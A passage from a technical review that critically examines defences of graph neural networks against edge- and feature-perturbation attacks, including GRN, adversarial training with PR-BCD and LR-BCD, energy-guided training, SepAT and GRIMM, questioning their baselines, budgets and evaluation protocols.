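The best evidence for the design comes from removing the edge signals, because this comparison keeps the amount of training data at 60%. Accuracy on clean Cora stayed at 87.7% without the signals. With 20% of the edges changed, removing the signals lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 63.5% on Cora and from 77.2% to 69.1% on Citeseer. Something about the edge signals clearly helps against this attack. One possible reason is that they bring in representations from the previous layer, which gives each node's original features a shorter route to the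 output.

Liu and colleagues also tried placing the edge signals before the node signals, after them, and in shuffled order, and found almost no difference. They take this as a sign that GRN recognises a hidden graph structure. A simpler explanation is that the layer takes a mean, which doesn't depend on order.

### How many labels did the other defences have?

Liu and colleagues don't state how much training data the other defences received, but the scores strongly suggest it was 10% of the nodes. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced ProGNN, trained every model on that share. It reported accuracies of 83.1%, 77.4%, 72.2% and 59.3% for RGCN as Metattack changed 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of Cora's edges. The GRN study reports similar figures of 83.5%, 77.2%, 72.7% and 59.3%. Its 69.8% for Elastic GNN is also close to the 70.5% in *Elastic Graph Neural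 Networks* (2021), which used the same 10% split.

The other defences probably trained on 10% of the labels, and GRN on two to six times as many. This difference matters because training on 60% of the labels instead of 20% raised GRN's accuracy on clean Citeseer from 75.7% to 83.3%.

ProGNN's scores are also inconsistent between papers. On Cora with 20% of the edges changed, its original paper reports 73.3% for ProGNN and 65.7% for Jaccard-GCN. The GRN study reports nearly the reverse, with 64.7% for ProGNN and 73.5% for Jaccard-GCN. If ProGNN's original score is used, GRN's lead over it with 20% of nodes seen in training shrinks from nine points to half a point.

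GRN's results look weakest on PubMed. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* also tested a GCN with all edges removed, leaving only the nodes' own features. With 10% of the labels, this model classified 84.1% of PubMed's test nodes correctly. No attack on edges can lower that figure, which is about seven points above GRN's best result after the 20% attack, so a defender would have done better to discard the edges. The same comparison favours GRN on Cora and Citeseer, where the model without edges scored 62.1% and 63.8%, though it too had fewer labels than GRN.

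*SFR-GNN* (2024) presents a faster defence against changes to edges. It reports 82.1% accuracy for its own model on Cora, with 10% of the nodes used for training and 10% of the edges changed by Metattack. At the same attack strength, GRN scored 79.5% with 20% of the nodes seen in training and 82.0% with 60%. The attacked graphs may differ, so small gaps mean little, but GRN doesn't appear to have a clear advantage. *SFR-GNN* compares its model with eight other defences but not with GRN, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication of GRN's results.

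### Were the unseen nodes really unseen?

Liu and colleagues call the data outside the training share "unseen" but don't say whether they removed those nodes and their edges before training or only hid the labels. If they only hid the labels, the experiment was an ordinary transductive one.

Removal looks doubtful because it would have left very few links to train on. A random 20% of Cora's nodes is about 542 papers. Both ends of a link fall within such a sample about 4% of the time, so about 217 of the 5,429 links would remain, less than one per paper on average. GRN would then have learned from a graph with almost no links and still reached 83.7% on the clean graph, about the same as defences that had probably trained on all of it. This is possible, since a model can learn mostly from features and use the links later, but it would have been a remarkable finding, and the paper doesn't mention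 it.

The false edges in the main test were also designed to attack a two-layer GCN, which has neither the weighted subgraphs nor the edge signals, rather than GRN itself. An adaptive attack doesn't look especially hard to build. The subgraph weights come from counting edges and walks, so an attacker could approximate them with smooth functions and follow the gradient, or try adding links to well-connected nodes. Until someone tests such an attack, GRN's scores show only how well it resists one designed for another model.

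### Was it the first?

The claim to be first is hard to defend. Two years earlier, the *Graph Robustness Benchmark* had ranked defended models in an inductive test with malicious new nodes. An adversarially trained graph attention network (a model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour) ranked highest. The adversarially trained GPRGNN of Gosch and colleagues had also shown a gain on withheld nodes.

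GRN may still be the first inductive architecture designed for robustness from the start. That is a much narrower claim, and GNNGuard weakens even that, because its edge weights also need only a node's neighbourhood.

### Is GraphSAGE already somewhat robust?

Liu and colleagues compare GRN without edge signals to a GraphSAGE that averages a node's neighbours, and expect such a model to be vulnerable. But the standard GraphSAGE has a modest advantage over plain averaging because concatenation lets it learn separate weights for the node and its neighbours.

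Suppose the model gives the account's own score a weight of 2 and the neighbours' mean a weight of 1. After the two false payments, the result is 2 × 1 + (1 + 1 − 3 − 3) / 4 = 1, and the model still flags the account. The owner now needs seven such businesses to avoid being flagged, compared with two against the averaging variant. With an own weight above 3, no number of them would be enough. But the more a model relies on the node itself, the less it gains from genuine neighbours, and the easier it is to fool with false features.

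GraphSAGE withstood Nettack better than GPRGNN on Cora in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021). Both models started at 82.2% accuracy on the targeted nodes. The attack lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy to 44.4% in one setting and 36.7% in another, and GPRGNN's to 29.4% and 21.7%. On Citeseer the gap between the models was smaller and GraphSAGE still lost more than half of its accuracy, so these results don't justify relying on it without a defense.

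GraphSAGE's random sampling of neighbours may also make it more robust. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) found GraphSAGE moderately robust on a related task, finding groups of closely linked nodes, with small losses in performance when 2% to 13% of the edges were missing. The paper tentatively attributes this to the sampling. That explanation is plausible for missing edges, because a model that samples neighbours is trained on partial neighbourhoods. It is less convincing for false edges, because if half of an account's neighbours are false, half of a random sample will be false too, on average.

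Ngo and colleagues include GraphSAGE among the undefended models in their 2026 benchmark. Of the newer designs, GJDNet comes closest to a robust GraphSAGE because it checks each neighbourhood for misleading similarities before combining the neighbours. GRIMM, from the same group as GRN, is a plug-in for models already in use.

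## Does adversarial training protect nodes that arrive later?

GRN relies on its architecture to resist attacks. Adversarial training can leave the architecture unchanged because it changes the training data instead. At every training step, the defender makes a new attack on the graph, and the model learns from the attacked version. Only the weights remain after training, so the model can run on any new node with suitable features.

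In 2023, Gosch and colleagues said they were the first to study adversarial training with the test nodes withheld during training. On small citation graphs, it protected new nodes well against changed edges, provided the model could also learn how much weight to give a node's neighbours. On the one large graph they tested, this kind of model gained only about a percentage point of accuracy, and it lost accuracy against one attack.

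### The training loop

The defender looks for weights $\theta$ that do well on the worst graph within the attacker's reach:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}} \in \mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})} \sum_{i \in L} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})_i, y_i\right)$$

As before, $\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G})$ holds the graphs that an attacker can make from the training graph within the budget, and $L$ the labelled nodes. As this is too hard to solve exactly, Gosch and colleagues alternate between attacking and training:

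1. Train normally for ten rounds, so that there is a sensible model to attack.
2. Attack the training graph with 20 gradient steps against the current weights.
3. Update the weights once on the attacked graph, then discard that graph.
4. Add the validation nodes, attack them in the same way, and save the weights if the loss is the lowest so far.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after 200 rounds without improvement or 3,000 rounds in all.

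They combine this with self-training, so the unlabelled training nodes also count, with pseudo-labels in place of true ones.

The method relies on the assumption that false edges around training nodes resemble those that new nodes will bring. If they do, the model can learn a general rule for handling them.

### Learning how far to trust each distance

Adversarial training can only produce models that the architecture can express. In a GCN, a fixed formula determines how much a node counts relative to its neighbours. Training the weights can change how the network uses the features, but it can't make a layer rely less on the neighbours.

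GPRGNN separates the two jobs. A small network that reads only a node's own features produces a first estimate for each node, and a polynomial of the adjacency matrix then mixes these estimates:

$$H = \text{MLP}_\theta(X), \qquad Z = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \hat{A}^k H\right)$$

The matrix $\hat{A}$ is the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix with self-links. The term $\hat{A}^k H$ combines the estimates of all nodes that a walk of $k$ steps can reach, and the coefficient $\gamma_k$ sets the weight of that term. Gosch and colleagues use $K = 10$, so the graph part of the model has eleven learned coefficients, which can be negative and are shared by all nodes.

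Several familiar models are special cases. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model is an MLP, and if only $\gamma_1$ is nonzero, it has the fixed filter of a single GCN layer. The older APPNP model fixes the coefficients using the personalised PageRank formula.

ChebNetII also learns a polynomial but builds it from different terms, the Chebyshev polynomials. They start with $T_0 = I$ and $T_1 = \hat{A}$ (here without self-links) and continue with

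$$T_k = 2\hat{A}\,T_{k-1} - T_{k-2}$$

So $T_2$ is $2\hat{A}^2 - I$, and a larger coefficient on it gives more weight to nodes two steps away and less to the node itself. Multiplying out the terms gives powers of $\hat{A}$ again, but this form is meant to stop the fitted polynomial from swinging wildly near the ends of its range, as high-degree polynomials tend to do.

Gosch and colleagues use the term "robust diffusion" for adversarial training combined with either model. Both models can approximate any filter on the graph, so training can search for one that withstands the attack and still fits the labels.

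### An attack small enough to use in training

Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and therefore about 3.9 million pairs that an attacker could link or unlink. Computing a gradient for every pair, 20 times per training round, soon becomes impossible as graphs grow. PR-BCD therefore works on one random block of pairs at a time. Like PGD, it describes the attack by numbers between 0 and 1, here the entries of a matrix $P$:

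$$\tilde{A} = A + (1 - 2A) \odot P$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Setting $P_{ij} = 1$ adds an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ if there is none and deletes the edge if there is one. Each step adjusts the entries in the current block as PGD would. The attack then replaces the entries that stayed at zero, or the lowest half of the block if that is more, with new random pairs. At the end, it treats each fractional entry as a probability and draws at random to decide whether to make that edge change.

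PR-BCD limits only the total number of changes. LR-BCD, which Gosch and colleagues introduced, also limits the changes at each node. Projecting exactly onto all these limits together is hard, so LR-BCD uses a greedy rule. It sorts the candidate changes by size and accepts each one if the total budget and the budgets of both end nodes still have room.

Suppose the attack may make two changes in total, but only one to the suspicious account from the five-number example. It rates a link from the account to one business at 0.9, a link from the account to another business at 0.8, and a link from one of the account's partners to the first business at 0.6. Without local limits, it would choose the links rated 0.9 and 0.8. LR-BCD chooses the 0.9 link, skips the 0.8 link because the account has no budget left, and chooses the 0.6 link, assuming the partner and the first business still have budget.

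The local budget is usually half of a node's links, or a quarter on arXiv, rounded down. The attacker therefore can't change the links of a node with only one link, or of a node with up to three links on arXiv, and can only attack it indirectly through its neighbours. A bank can't assume that fraudsters will leave the links of brand-new accounts alone, so robust accuracy under LR-BCD is probably somewhat optimistic for such accounts.

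### What happens without a local budget

The five-number example shows why the limit matters for training. Suppose the model adds $\gamma_0$ times the account's own score to $\gamma_1$ times the average score of the account and its neighbours, with $\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 = 1$. The account's score is 1, and each false edge again connects it to a business with a score of −3.

| False edges in training | Average | $\gamma_0$ needed to flag the account |
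|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | anything above 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | above 0.375 |
| 20 | −2.5 | above 0.71 |
| no limit | approaches −3 | 0.75 |

A model trained against an attacker with unlimited edges per node must give the node's own score a weight of $\gamma_0 = 0.75$, which makes it worse at classifying nodes when there is no attack. Suppose another fraudulent account looks slightly honest, with a score of −0.5, and has two genuine partners with scores of 1. The average of the three scores is 0.5. With $\gamma_0 = 0.4$, the result is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, and the model flags the account. With $\gamma_0 = 0.75$, the result is −0.375 + 0.125 = −0.25, and the model misses the account even without an attack.

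Gosch and colleagues saw the same tendency in trained models. On Karate Club, a small network of friendships in a sports club, GPRGNN learned a diffusion that almost ignored the graph when trained without local limits, but still used the graph when trained with them. On four citation graphs, training without local limits pushed the coefficients for odd distances close to zero and left mainly $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$, with some $\gamma_4$. They interpret this as the model relying on the node itself, since information that travels one step out and one step back returns to the node where it started.

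This interpretation is probably too strong for the citation graphs. $\hat{A}$ includes self-links, so two-step walks also end at direct neighbours. If every node has two neighbours and a self-link, only three of the nine two-step walks from a node return to it. The accuracy is also too high for models that ignore the edges. GPRGNN trained without local limits classified 82.5% of new Cora-ML nodes correctly on the clean graph, while an MLP gets around 60%. Pseudo-labels would raise the MLP's score, but are unlikely to add 20 points. So training without local limits reduces how much a model relies on a node's neighbours, and nearly eliminates this reliance on Karate Club, but the citation models evidently still used the edges.

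### How many changes is 5%?

A 5% budget on Cora-ML allows about 399 changes, not the 798 that Gosch and colleagues cite to support their case for local limits. Their figure counts each link twice. The graph's 2,810 nodes have an average of 5.68 links each, which gives 15,961 link ends. Each link has two ends, so the graph has about 7,980 links.

The argument still holds after the correction, because 399 changes is still 70 times the number of links the average node has. Many of the nodes that PR-BCD attacked successfully in the paper's tests had received more changes than they had links.

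The tests themselves don't seem to share the mistake, because the formula for the budget divides by two:

$$\Delta = \left\lfloor \epsilon \sum_{u \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{d_u}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of attacked nodes, $d_u$ is the number of edges of node $u$, and $\epsilon$ is the stated percentage, which applies to the attacked nodes' edges, not to all edges in the graph. A tenth of Cora-ML is 281 nodes, so an attack at 25% changes about 200 edges, which is fewer than one per test node and 2.5% of all edges in the graph.

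### Results on withheld nodes

On Citeseer, Gosch and colleagues tested two models with an adaptive attack, LR-BCD at 25%. The attack lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy on new nodes from 72.0% to 45.3%, but lowered the accuracy of a GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training only from 73.7% to 70.1%. The GPRGNN was therefore almost as accurate under attack as the GCN was without one, and it lost no accuracy on clean data.

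How much of this comes from adversarial training? The table separates the parts, with all attacked figures at 25% under LR-BCD.

| Model on Citeseer | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Self-training, attacked | Self-training and adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 45.3% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Graph attention network | 68.4% | 29.4% | 38.6% | 53.7% |
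| APPNP | 72.2% | 48.3% | 54.0% | 56.4% |
| ChebNetII | 73.1% | 55.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |

Adversarial training improves a plain GCN by 1.7 points over self-training alone, which is less than the measurement uncertainty. It improves GPRGNN by 6.4 points. On Cora-ML, the gains are 3.6 points for the GCN and 8.9 for GPRGNN. GPRGNN also gains more from self-training, so most of its advantage over the GCN is already present without adversarial training.

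Graph attention networks gain the most from adversarial training, 15 points, but they start from a very low level. Gosch and colleagues write that an adversarially trained attention network is no more robust than a GCN, but their figures support this only for attacks with a local budget. Without a local budget, the attention network trained on the same attack kept 59.8% on Citeseer, compared with 43.8% for the GCN. An attention network can also learn to give a neighbour less weight, so flexibility may matter more than the particular polynomial.

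The results for Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND are useful in their own right. These were the two defences that kept some advantage in the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues, where the test nodes were present in training. With the test nodes withheld, Soft-Median-GDC kept 61.5% on Citeseer, 16 points more than the GCN, so its gain there is genuine. In a separate series of runs GRAND kept 59.7%, the GCN 41.7% and the adversarially trained GPRGNN 64.6%. (A standard attack doesn't correct for GRAND's noisy gradients, so this figure may flatter it.)

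GPRGNN's lead over both is smaller than it looks. Soft-Median-GDC had neither self-training nor adversarial training in this comparison, and GPRGNN with self-training alone beat it by only about two points. GPRGNN's score also differed by more than five points between the two series, although both used the same graph and kind of attack. Each figure is an average over three splits, and each Citeseer test set has only about 210 nodes.

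The same pattern holds on other graphs. These results are for GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training, and the attack is again LR-BCD at 25%.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | Trained GPRGNN, clean | Trained GPRGNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 48.5% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| PubMed | 77.4% | 52.8% | 80.5% | 74.7% |
| WikiCS | 74.6% | 35.4% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% | 15.8% | 37.8% | 33.8% |

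Squirrel is a graph of Wikipedia pages whose neighbours mostly belong to different classes. It is the clearest case where robustness lowers clean accuracy. The adversarially trained GPRGNN scores 4.2 points below the GCN and 2.2 below an ordinary GPRGNN on clean data, but it loses only four points to an attack that takes the GCN below random guessing, which is about 20% with five classes. Unlike a similarity filter, GPRGNN's learned coefficients don't assume that neighbours are alike, and they can become negative if neighbours tend to be different.

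### The large graph with later papers

The new nodes in these experiments are a random tenth of a finished graph. The arXiv graph is split by time, so its test nodes are papers that appeared later. It is also much larger, and all its training nodes have labels, so self-training adds nothing and any gain must come from adversarial training. Gosch and colleagues trained against attacks at 5% and tested at up to 10%.

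| Model and training on arXiv | Clean | LR-BCD at 10% | PR-BCD at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 71.9% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| GPRGNN, trained on LR-BCD | 70.9% | 53.5% | 48.4% |
| GPRGNN, trained on PR-BCD | 70.3% | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| APPNP, ordinary | 70.6% | 48.4% | 46.9% |
| APPNP, trained on LR-BCD | 68.2% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| APPNP, trained on PR-BCD | 68.2% | 52.6% | 44.7% |

GPRGNN trained on LR-BCD gains 1.2 points against LR-BCD and loses 1.0 on clean data. Against PR-BCD, the adversarially trained models do worse than the ordinarily trained one, even when PR-BCD was used in training. APPNP, which has fixed coefficients, gains more from LR-BCD training and ends up slightly ahead of GPRGNN, the reverse of the citation results above.

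Adversarial training looks better in a plot of accuracy against the attack budget. According to Gosch and colleagues, a GPRGNN adversarially trained at a 10% budget withstands twice as many changed edges as a normally trained one before its accuracy falls below that of an MLP. They attribute the mixed results to the different structure of the graph, where attacks at 1% or 2% are already very effective and change a great many edges.

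The attacks may be part of the problem too. PR-BCD can make any change that LR-BCD is allowed to make, so at equal budgets it should do at least as much damage. But at a 1% budget it did less, leaving the ordinary GPRGNN with 64.8% accuracy, compared with 63.9% under LR-BCD. PR-BCD had therefore not found the worst changes, and differences of a point or two in such a table don't show which model is safer. Still, the most realistic test of later nodes shows nothing like the 25-point advantage over a GCN on Citeseer.

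### When the real attack differs from the training attack

A defender has to pick an attack to train on without knowing which one will come. For GPRGNN on Citeseer, a wrong guess between the two block-wise attacks costs little:

| GPRGNN's training on Citeseer | LR-BCD at 25% | PR-BCD at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training only | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| Trained on LR-BCD | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| Trained on PR-BCD | 68.5% | 64.3% |

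Against each attack, the model trained on that attack does best, but the model trained on the other attack still beats self-training alone. Training on PR-BCD also helped against PGD, where GPRGNN kept 64.8% accuracy, compared with 57.6% after ordinary training. Against DICE, which deletes links within classes and adds links between them without using gradients, GPRGNN kept 73.1% with PR-BCD training and 70.9% with ordinary training.

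All of these attacks change edges after training and differ mainly in how they choose which edges to change. Gosch and colleagues did not test attacks that change node features. Training against false edges teaches a model to rely more on a node's own features, so an adversarially trained GPRGNN could share the weakness of GNNGuard and RUNG against changed texts. Someone should measure this before a bank uses the model on customers who write their own profiles. Adversarial training also assumes a clean training graph, because if an attacker has already poisoned the graph, the attacks that the defender generates for training start from corrupted data.

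### Training guided by graph energy

A later method generates its training attacks from a property of the adjacency matrix. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, published that December by a different group from the designers of GRN, start from the singular values that SVD-GCN also uses. Graph subspace energy adds up a middle range of these pattern strengths $\sigma_i$:

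$$\text{GSE}(A) = \sum_{i=k_1+1}^{k_2} \sigma_i(A)$$

They observed that this sum rises as an attack changes more edges. The earlier example of two groups of ten accounts shows why it might. Its two patterns each have strength 10, and all other singular values are zero. Adding one false link between the groups barely changes the two strong values, which become 10.11 and 9.91. But it also creates two new values of 0.91 and 0.89, so the energy outside the two main patterns rises from 0 to 1.80. An unusual but honest payment between the groups would have exactly the same effect, so the energy measures irregularity whether or not it is malicious.

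The training objective adds the energy to what the attacker maximises:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\tilde{A} \in \mathcal{B}(A)} \left\{\mathcal{L}(\theta, \tilde{A}) + \mu\,\text{GSE}(\tilde{A})\right\}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss and $\mu$ the weight of the energy term. In practice the inner loop takes a gradient step that raises the loss and then decomposes the matrix. It keeps the $k_1$ strongest patterns, adds a constant to the strength of the next ones up to $k_2$, and drops the rest. The result is a matrix full of fractional links. The algorithm as Liu and colleagues list it has no step that turns them back into whole edges or checks them against the budget, so the model trains on graphs that no attacker could produce.

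They also offer two approximations for larger graphs. Randomised SVD gets the main patterns from a random projection of the matrix. The Nyström method reconstructs the matrix from a random sample of its columns and scales the whole result, which also strengthens the main patterns.

The tests are inductive and follow the protocol of Gosch and colleagues. They use gradient attacks that appear to target each trained model directly, and the method does not hide the model's gradient. The table gives GPRGNN's accuracy on new nodes at 25%.

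| GPRGNN's training | Cora, LR-BCD | Cora, PR-BCD | Citeseer, LR-BCD | Citeseer, PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9% | 65.6% | 58.1% | 61.2% |
| On LR-BCD | 69.6% | 67.6% | 65.4% | 62.9% |
| Highest energy among random graphs | 73.3% | 70.3% | 65.1% | 71.6% |
| Graph subspace energy | 73.4% | 72.5% | 70.3% | 68.1% |
| The same with Nyström | 73.2% | 76.3% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The gains over standard adversarial training reach about ten points. The training never uses LR-BCD or PR-BCD, so these gains are evidence that a model can resist attacks it hasn't trained on.

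The result in the random graphs row is surprising. The defender makes several random changes to the graph, picks the version with the highest energy and trains on it, without looking at the model's loss. On Cora, this does nearly four points better under LR-BCD than training on a real attack. Either energy is a very good guide to which graphs to train on, or the standard adversarial training in this comparison was weaker than it should have been.

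Comparing the two papers makes the second explanation more likely. On Cora-ML under LR-BCD at 25%, the undefended GCN scored 67.5% in the paper by Liu and colleagues but only 48.5% in the earlier one by Gosch and colleagues, so the later attack was evidently milder or the splits were very different. Yet the GPRGNN trained on LR-BCD scored only 68.9% in the later paper, compared with 74.4% in the earlier one. Against the earlier results, the best energy-based score on Cora-ML, 75.0% with APPNP, is no real advance, and neither is the 70.3% on Citeseer. On Cora, some advantage remains, at 73.4% against 70.0%.

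Liu and colleagues also claim better accuracy on clean graphs, but the size of the gain depends on the reported baseline score. In one comparison, the ordinary GPRGNN classifies 63.6% of new Citeseer nodes correctly, 13 points below the energy-based model's 76.5%. In another, the ordinary model scores 74.4%, and the gain is two points.

The spreads over ten runs also need caution, because several are exactly zero on the clean graph, which would be odd if each run had used a new split or even a newly trained model. If all ten runs share one split of Citeseer, the choice of its roughly 214 test nodes alone leaves an uncertainty of about three points. The method also doesn't always do best. On WikiCS with PR-BCD at 25%, the Nyström version kept 61.5%, compared with 63.4% for standard training on LR-BCD.

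### Training against changed features

SepAT, from October 2026, defends against changes to features. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) found a formula for the worst change to the features of a simplified GCN, so the defender doesn't need an inner loop to search for it.

The simplification is to drop the non-linear functions, as Nettack also does. A change $\Delta X$ to the features then changes the output of a two-layer GCN by $\hat{A}^2\,\Delta X\,W$, where $W = W^{(0)}W^{(1)}$ is the product of the two weight matrices. The attacker wants to make this as large as possible while the squared changes add up to at most $\delta^2$. The best choice separates into a part for the graph and a part for the weights:

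$$\Delta X^* = \delta\,\frac{s}{\|s\|}\,w_1^\top, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{d_i + 1}$$

The vector $w_1$ is the direction in feature space that $W$ amplifies most. The vector $s$ sets each node's share of the change. It is the one pattern that $\hat{A}$ passes on at full strength. For any graph, multiplying $s$ by $\hat{A}$ gives $s$ again, and $\hat{A}$ does not enlarge any other pattern. A node with eight links gets a change of relative size 3, and a node with three links gets a change of relative size 2.

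SepAT computes this change at every training step and penalises the model if its output moves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\|W^{(0)}\|_F^2 + \frac{\alpha}{|L|}\sum_{u \in L}\sum_{s' \in \{+1,-1\}}\left\|f_\theta(A, X + s'\Delta X^*)_u - f_\theta(A, X)_u\right\|_2^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, and the second term keeps the weights small. The last term applies the change in both directions, because the real model includes the non-linear functions left out earlier and may react differently to each direction. Shrinking the weights alone would not protect the model, because halving all the outputs halves the attack's effect but also halves the gap between the right class and the next one.

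| Graph | Ordinary GCN, clean | Ordinary GCN, attacked | SepAT, clean | SepAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 16.0% | 82.2% | 41.3% |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 15.4% | 68.2% | 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 40.6% | 75.9% | 42.6% |

On Cora and Citeseer, whose features record only whether a word occurs, the gains at $\delta = 10$ are large, but accuracy under attack is still poor. On Cora it is 41.3%, not far above the roughly 30% that always guessing the largest topic would give. On PubMed, which has continuous features, SepAT lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 2.0. Mafi and colleagues explain this by noting that the weight direction accounts for only about a quarter of the damage there. The rest comes from how the attack divides the change among the nodes, which SepAT doesn't address.

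The attack in this test changes the features of every node by small fractions, which a fraudster couldn't do to word lists because a paper can't contain 0.01 of a word. For a Cora paper with three links, the total change at $\delta = 10$ has a length of about 0.17, spread over up to 1,433 words. The same study also tested whole-word changes, with a version of the attack aimed at single nodes. Changing one word of the target itself fooled an undefended GCN on 13% of targets in Cora, and changing five fooled it on 23%. Those figures are closer to the real danger, but the SepAT results don't cover this version of the attack.

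Mafi and colleagues ran the SepAT experiments on the standard transductive split. The penalty applies only to labelled nodes, so it doesn't leak clean predictions for the test nodes as self-training does. Still, the gains remain unconfirmed for nodes absent from training. The method could be tested on such nodes, since it needs only the weights and the node degrees of the training graph.

A more serious gap is that the test includes no adaptive attack. It uses the same formula that the training defends against, and Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try attacks in other directions. Suppose the weights respond to one direction with strength 5 and to another with strength 4. Training may steady the model's output along the first direction but not the second. An attacker could then use the second to get 80% of the effect that the first had before training, with the same budget.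 Gradient attacks on the trained model would test for this weakness.

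## Can an existing model be protected without replacing it?

Adversarial training and GRN both require the defender to train a new model. A bank that has spent years tuning a GraphSAGE model to its own data may prefer to keep it and change only its input graph. The bank can clean the training graph, which helps against poisoning, or repair each incoming graph before classification, which helps against evasion. The Jaccard filter and the low-rank step of SVD-GCN are simple add-ons that do this, and newer ones learn what to remove.

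For new nodes, repairing the graph at classification time matters more than cleaning the training graph, because their false edges only arrive with them. GPR-GAE, an add-on that works at classification time, beat adversarial training under adaptive attack when the test nodes were withheld from training. The evidence for cleaning the training graph is weaker.

### Nodes that change direction during training

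Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GRIMM*, present an add-on against poisoned edges that works while the protected model trains. They belong to the group that designed GRN. Training runs in rounds called epochs, and after each one GRIMM records every node's representation at one layer, usually the last but one. This record is the node's feature trajectory:

$$\mathcal{T}_i = [z_i^{(0)}, z_i^{(1)}, z_i^{(2)}, \dots]$$

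The idea came from an experiment in which a four-layer GCN was trained on a version of Cora poisoned with Metattack. The nodes that the GCN misclassified had moved differently from the others. According to the paper, a poisoned node first moves towards its true class, then turns and ends up in the wrong one.

GRIMM also needs a trajectory for each edge to find the one responsible. Most models combine all the neighbours' messages, so GRIMM has to calculate each edge's contribution. For a GCN, it computes the effect of the latest weight change on a graph with only that edge. For GraphSAGE, it blocks the messages from all other neighbours and runs the layer again. A graph attention network already computes a separate message for each neighbour.

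The defender usually has no examples of poisoned trajectories. GRIMM gets round this with negative selection, a method modelled on the immune system. At regular checkpoints during training, it goes through these steps:

1. A small generator network produces many possible trajectories. A bound on how they can turn from one epoch to the next rules out those that training could not produce.
2. GRIMM compares them with trajectories from a part of the graph that the defender knows to be clean. It discards every candidate whose mean squared difference from a normal trajectory is below a threshold, and keeps the rest as detectors.
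3. GRIMM flags trajectories in the suspect part of the graph that resemble the detectors.
4. If a flagged node has a flagged edge, GRIMM deletes that edge. If all the node's edges look normal, GRIMM assumes that the attacker deleted one and searches for the missing edge.
5. GRIMM resets the model's weights to those of a few epochs earlier, and training continues on the repaired graph.

Suppose each trajectory has four values, scaled to start at 0 and end at 1, and a normal one is 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1. GRIMM discards the candidate 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1 because its mean squared difference from the normal trajectory is 0.005, below a threshold of 0.05. The candidate 0, −0.4, 0.3, 1 starts in the wrong direction and differs by 0.265, so GRIMM keeps it as a detector. If a poisoned account produces 0, −0.3, 0.2, 1, GRIMM flags the account because its trajectory differs from the detector by only 0.005.

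The rule is less clear with more than one detector. Liu and colleagues write that GRIMM flags a trajectory if its average difference from all detectors is below the threshold. But the detectors are supposed to cover every abnormal shape, so hardly any trajectory can be close to all of them. The implementation probably uses the difference from the closest detector instead.

### Does poisoning always leave a trace?

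Liu and colleagues present a theorem that poisoned and unaffected nodes always have distinguishable trajectories. Their proof models the attack as a disturbance that is negligible in early epochs and dominates later, so it assumes the change of direction that GRIMM is meant to detect. A node surrounded by false edges could instead move toward the wrong class from the first epoch and have a smooth trajectory. An unusual node's trajectory might also waver without any attack.

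Another limitation is that Liu and colleagues derive the bound in the first step only for the GCN. For graph attention networks and GraphSAGE, they use a constant found by experiment, so the theory doesn't cover GraphSAGE, the model that did best with GRIMM on Cora and Citeseer. The table shows accuracy after Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

| Graph | GCN | GCN with GRIMM | Attention network | Attention network with GRIMM | GraphSAGE | GraphSAGE with GRIMM |
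|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59.0% | 73.5% | 59.1% | 73.8% | 63.9% | 79.5% |
| Citeseer | 62.7% | 70.8% | 60.1% | 72.4% | 68.8% | 76.9% |
| PubMed | 70.0% | 75.1% | 69.9% | 79.3% | 72.1% | 74.1% |
| Polblogs | 52.3% | 82.1% | 50.3% | 81.0% | 54.1% | 78.6% |

GRIMM helps every model on every graph, and the gains on Polblogs, whose nodes have no features, are very large. But Liu and colleagues gave it a considerable advantage by keeping a random tenth of each graph free of attack as a reference. A bank might have such a reference if its staff had checked a tenth of all accounts by hand. When GRIMM took its normal trajectories from another graph instead, the attention network's accuracy on Cora fell from 73.8% to 65.7%, and GraphSAGE's from 79.5% to 75.4%.

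Older defences sometimes do as well as GRIMM or better. Jaccard-GCN scored 73.2% on Cora, about the same as the GCN with GRIMM. Because Jaccard-GCN is itself just a filter in front of a GCN, it also casts doubt on the claim that GRIMM is the first plug-and-play defence against poisoning. On PubMed, SVD-GCN scored 81.5% and ProGNN 82.6%, both higher than any model with GRIMM in the table. However, the same group's GRN study reported scores about eight points lower for these two defences at the same attack strength, so the PubMed comparisons are weak evidence for or against GRIMM.

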